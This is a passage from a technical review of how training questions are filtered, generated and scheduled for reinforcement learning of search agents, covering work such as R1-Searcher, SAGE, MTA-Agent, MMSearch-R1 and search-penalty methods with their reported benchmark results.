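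The model trained with difficult questions wrote longer responses and searched more. It averaged 60.8% on three test sets, compared with 58.8% for the other model. *R1-Searcher* reports this gain as 3.4%, which is the relative improvement. Most of the gain came from HotpotQA, where the score rose from 61.8% to 65.4%. On Bamboogle, the score rose from 51.2% to 52.8%, a difference of two questions.

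The model could search during this test, so a question can take 20 attempts because the model doesn't know the facts, because the search engine rarely finds them, or because the reasoning is hard. The experiment therefore supports training on harder questions in general, but only indirectly supports removing questions the model can answer from memory.

The mix of sources had a larger effect. Training on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA together gave an average of 60.6%, compared with 54.6% for HotpotQA alone and 43.6% for 2WikiMultiHopQA alone, and led to more searches than either. The 2WikiMultiHopQA model did worse than the HotpotQA model even though it earned higher rewards during training. *R1-Searcher* attributes this to overfitting on a training set with little variety.

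The retrained Search-R1 models from May 2026 allow a similar comparison, because half were trained on NQ, where most questions need only one fact, and half on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA models searched more on all six test sets, by 0.13 searches per question on TriviaQA, around 0.2 on NQ, PopQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 0.30 on MuSiQue. Training on harder questions apparently made the models search more even on easy questions where one search would be enough.

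The effect of the training questions depends on the starting model, which these averages don't show. On the single-fact test sets, all four chat-tuned models searched more after training on HotpotQA, by between 0.17 and 0.78 searches per question. Of the four raw models, three hardly changed and one searched less, dropping from 1.79 to 1.41 searches per question. NQ and HotpotQA also differ in style and in how people wrote the questions, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

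### Writing questions to order

Filtering can discard most of a dataset, and the remaining questions may still need only one or two searches. Several groups therefore generate new questions. Models have probably read much of the 2018 Wikipedia, so a question based on it has to be about something obscure or combine facts in an unfamiliar way.

*SAGE* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) takes the second approach. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is given a random Wikipedia passage and a target of three to seven searches, then searches for related facts and writes a question and answer. A second copy of the model tries to answer the question four times. The question passes if at least one attempt gives the intended answer and the shortest correct attempt used at least the target number of searches.

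Only 18% of first drafts passed. Xu and colleagues examined drafts that were too easy. In 35% of them, one document contained several of the facts, and in 21%, a single query returned several of the documents. A question that seems to take five steps may therefore need only two. They then showed the writer the records of the attempts and asked for a new version. After three rounds, half of the questions passed.

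Counting searches also identifies some questions that an agent can answer from memory. A correct attempt with no searches has a count of zero, and Xu and colleagues leave out any question that needs fewer than two searches. But an agent may search for something it already knows, so the count can't replace a closed-book test.

They trained a chat-tuned seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 of their questions and compared it with a model trained on 20,000 questions from MuSiQue. On MuSiQue's own test questions, their model scored 22.3% and the MuSiQue-trained model scored 21.6%. On FRAMES, a set of questions written by people, the scores were 32.3% and 25.0%. A published Search-R1 model, trained on about 150,000 questions from NQ and HotpotQA, scored 18.9% on MuSiQue and 26.2% on FRAMES. A language model graded all three models in the tests, but Search-R1 was trained on exact match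 while the other two were also graded by a language model in training, so the comparison with the MuSiQue-trained model is fairer. Each FRAMES score is based on only 300 questions.

In *MTA-Agent*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026) build questions about images by adding one linked fact at a time. They begin with existing questions and discard those that general knowledge can answer without the image. If the answer to the first question is a company, they might next ask who founded it, and the final question mentions neither the company nor the founder. They then enter the combined question into a search engine and discard it if the search returns the answer directly.

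Peng and colleagues also look for steps that a model would not predict. A weaker model generates a search query for the combined question, and a program compares it with the query that found the fact. When there are several possible next steps, the researchers choose the one whose query shares the fewest words with the weaker model's query.

After reinforcement learning on the resulting 21,000 examples, the model ran a web search on 99% of test questions, up from 72%, and its average number of steps rose from 2.27 to 4.28. But people who checked a sample of the generated questions judged only 89.4% of the single-step answers correct. If errors are independent, all three added steps in a four-step question are correct only about 71% of the time. A model that searches well will sometimes get no reward because the reference answer is wrong. People also judged that about a quarter of the questions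 didn't need the image.

### Obscure, recent and invented facts

For *MMSearch-R1*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) sampled 10,000 concepts from a list that includes both common things, such as cars and trees, and obscure ones, such as the thylacine, an extinct marsupial. For each concept, they found an image and a web page and had GPT-4o write a factual question. A model is less likely to remember answers about obscure things, but they still had to test which questions their model could answer without searching.

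Recent facts give a stronger guarantee, because a model can't remember events from after its training data ends. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is a benchmark whose questions depend on facts from the previous 90 days and leave out world-famous events. Its researchers built it after finding that search agents often guess an answer from memory and then search mainly to confirm it. Such an agent may be unable to find an answer it hasn't already guessed.

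The same approach could work for training, but it needs a search engine that covers recent events, which the 2018 Wikipedia does not. The questions would also need replacing whenever researchers start from a newer model. Questions about invented facts would avoid that problem, since any model that didn't search could only guess the answers. But somebody would have to write documents containing those facts, and a model trained on a small made-up collection might do worse with real search results.

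### Questions the model can still learn from

A training question must be one that the model cannot answer from memory but can sometimes answer by searching. If its searches never lead to the answer, every rollout scores zero and the model learns nothing.

Generated questions can get too hard, as Xu and colleagues found when they trained the same model on questions from each round of rewriting, using 20,000 examples each time.

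| Rounds of rewriting | Searches needed | Score on similar questions | MuSiQue | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 33.6% | 18.7% | 29.0% |
| 1 | 4.1 | 33.6% | 19.5% | 29.3% |
| 2 | 4.6 | 38.1% | 22.3% | 32.3% |
| 3 | 4.9 | 34.1% | 20.9% | 28.1% |

The third round produced the hardest questions, but its model scored lower than the second round's on all three test sets, although each result comes from one training run. Xu and colleagues conclude that difficulty has to be balanced against what the model can learn.

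Peng and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter model averaged 45.2% on four benchmarks after training on existing image questions. Adding only four-step questions raised the average to 45.4%, and adding two- and three-step questions as well raised it to 46.2%. A wider range of images and topics then raised it to 49.5%, so variety helped more than the number of steps, as it had in *R1-Searcher*.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) selects questions in this middle range before training. The starting model attempts each question eight times with its search tools, and the researchers keep only those it solves one, two or three times. This left about 2,200 of 36,614 candidates. A rollout can include up to 100 tool calls, so rollouts that provide no training signal can waste a lot of compute. But this selection doesn't show whether the model remembered the answer in its successful attempts, so it can't replace the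 closed-book filter.

Researchers can also present questions in order of difficulty, which is called a curriculum. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes systems that filter questions and then schedule them so that training concentrates on the difficulty at which the model learns most. *R1-Searcher* uses a simple curriculum. Its short first stage rewards searching and contains only questions of medium difficulty. Difficult questions appear in the second stage, when the reward starts to depend on the answer.

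*Search-GRT* (2026) makes searching easier without making the questions easier. Early in training, a model writes poor queries and rarely finds what it needs. *Search-GRT* uses the known evidence for each question to limit what the search engine can return, so a poor query is more likely to find the right document. This raises q_T in the formula, while the closed-book filter lowers q_M, and both changes widen the gap in favour of searching. A filtered question is also more useful if the model's first attempts sometimes succeed.

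### Searching when there is no need

A model trained only on questions it can't answer from memory is never rewarded for answering directly. This training doesn't teach it when it can skip a search, so it may search even for facts it knows, such as the capital of Norway. Each needless search takes time and costs money, and some will turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

Wu and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping some of the easy questions. They first trained a model on all the questions they had collected, then ran it eight times on each. They discarded the questions it never answered correctly. They labelled a question search-free if the model answered it correctly at least once without searching, and search-required if it answered correctly only after searching. The final training set had about 3,400 search-required questions and 1,600 search-free ones.

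These labels depend on how often the model chose to search. A question would count as search-required if the model searched in all eight rollouts, even if it knew the answer. Running the model with its search tools disabled would avoid this.

Wu and colleagues also reduced the reward for a correct answer if the model had searched. When they left out either this penalty or the balanced question set, the model soon searched on nearly every question, though it earned a slightly higher reward.

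To learn to skip unneeded searches, a model needs both a search penalty and training questions it can answer from memory. On a question that memory can't answer, a correct answer after a search still earns some reward despite the penalty, while answering directly earns nothing. Without the penalty, the model earns the same reward on easy questions whether or not it searches.

With both, the seven-billion-parameter model averaged 54.6% on five test sets. The same model without reinforcement learning scored 51.6% when Wu and colleagues made it search twice for every question. The trained model searched about a third less, and mostly where its memory was weak. Its search rate was 88.5% on a set of questions about recent news, where the untrained model got 12.8% right without searching, and 42.5% on a set where the untrained model got 38.4% right.

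Tang and colleagues keep all the questions and repeat the closed-book test throughout training, which also deals with the fourth step of the filter. For each question, the current model produces one group of rollouts with search disabled and another with search enabled. If enough of the search-free rollouts are correct, every search on that question incurs a penalty. If none is correct but some rollouts with search are, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the smallest number that any correct rollout needed. Unclear cases incur no penalty.

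The penalties apply only to fully correct answers, and they begin when accuracy on held-out questions stops improving, so the model can first learn to search well. A chat-tuned seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way averaged 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question, compared with 42.9% and 1.25 for Search-R1. On TriviaQA, where the untrained model could answer 55.7% of questions from memory, the trained model made half as many searches as Search-R1. On MuSiQue, where the untrained model could answer only 8.8% from memory, the trained model made almost as many searches as Search-R1, 1.30 compared with 1.38.
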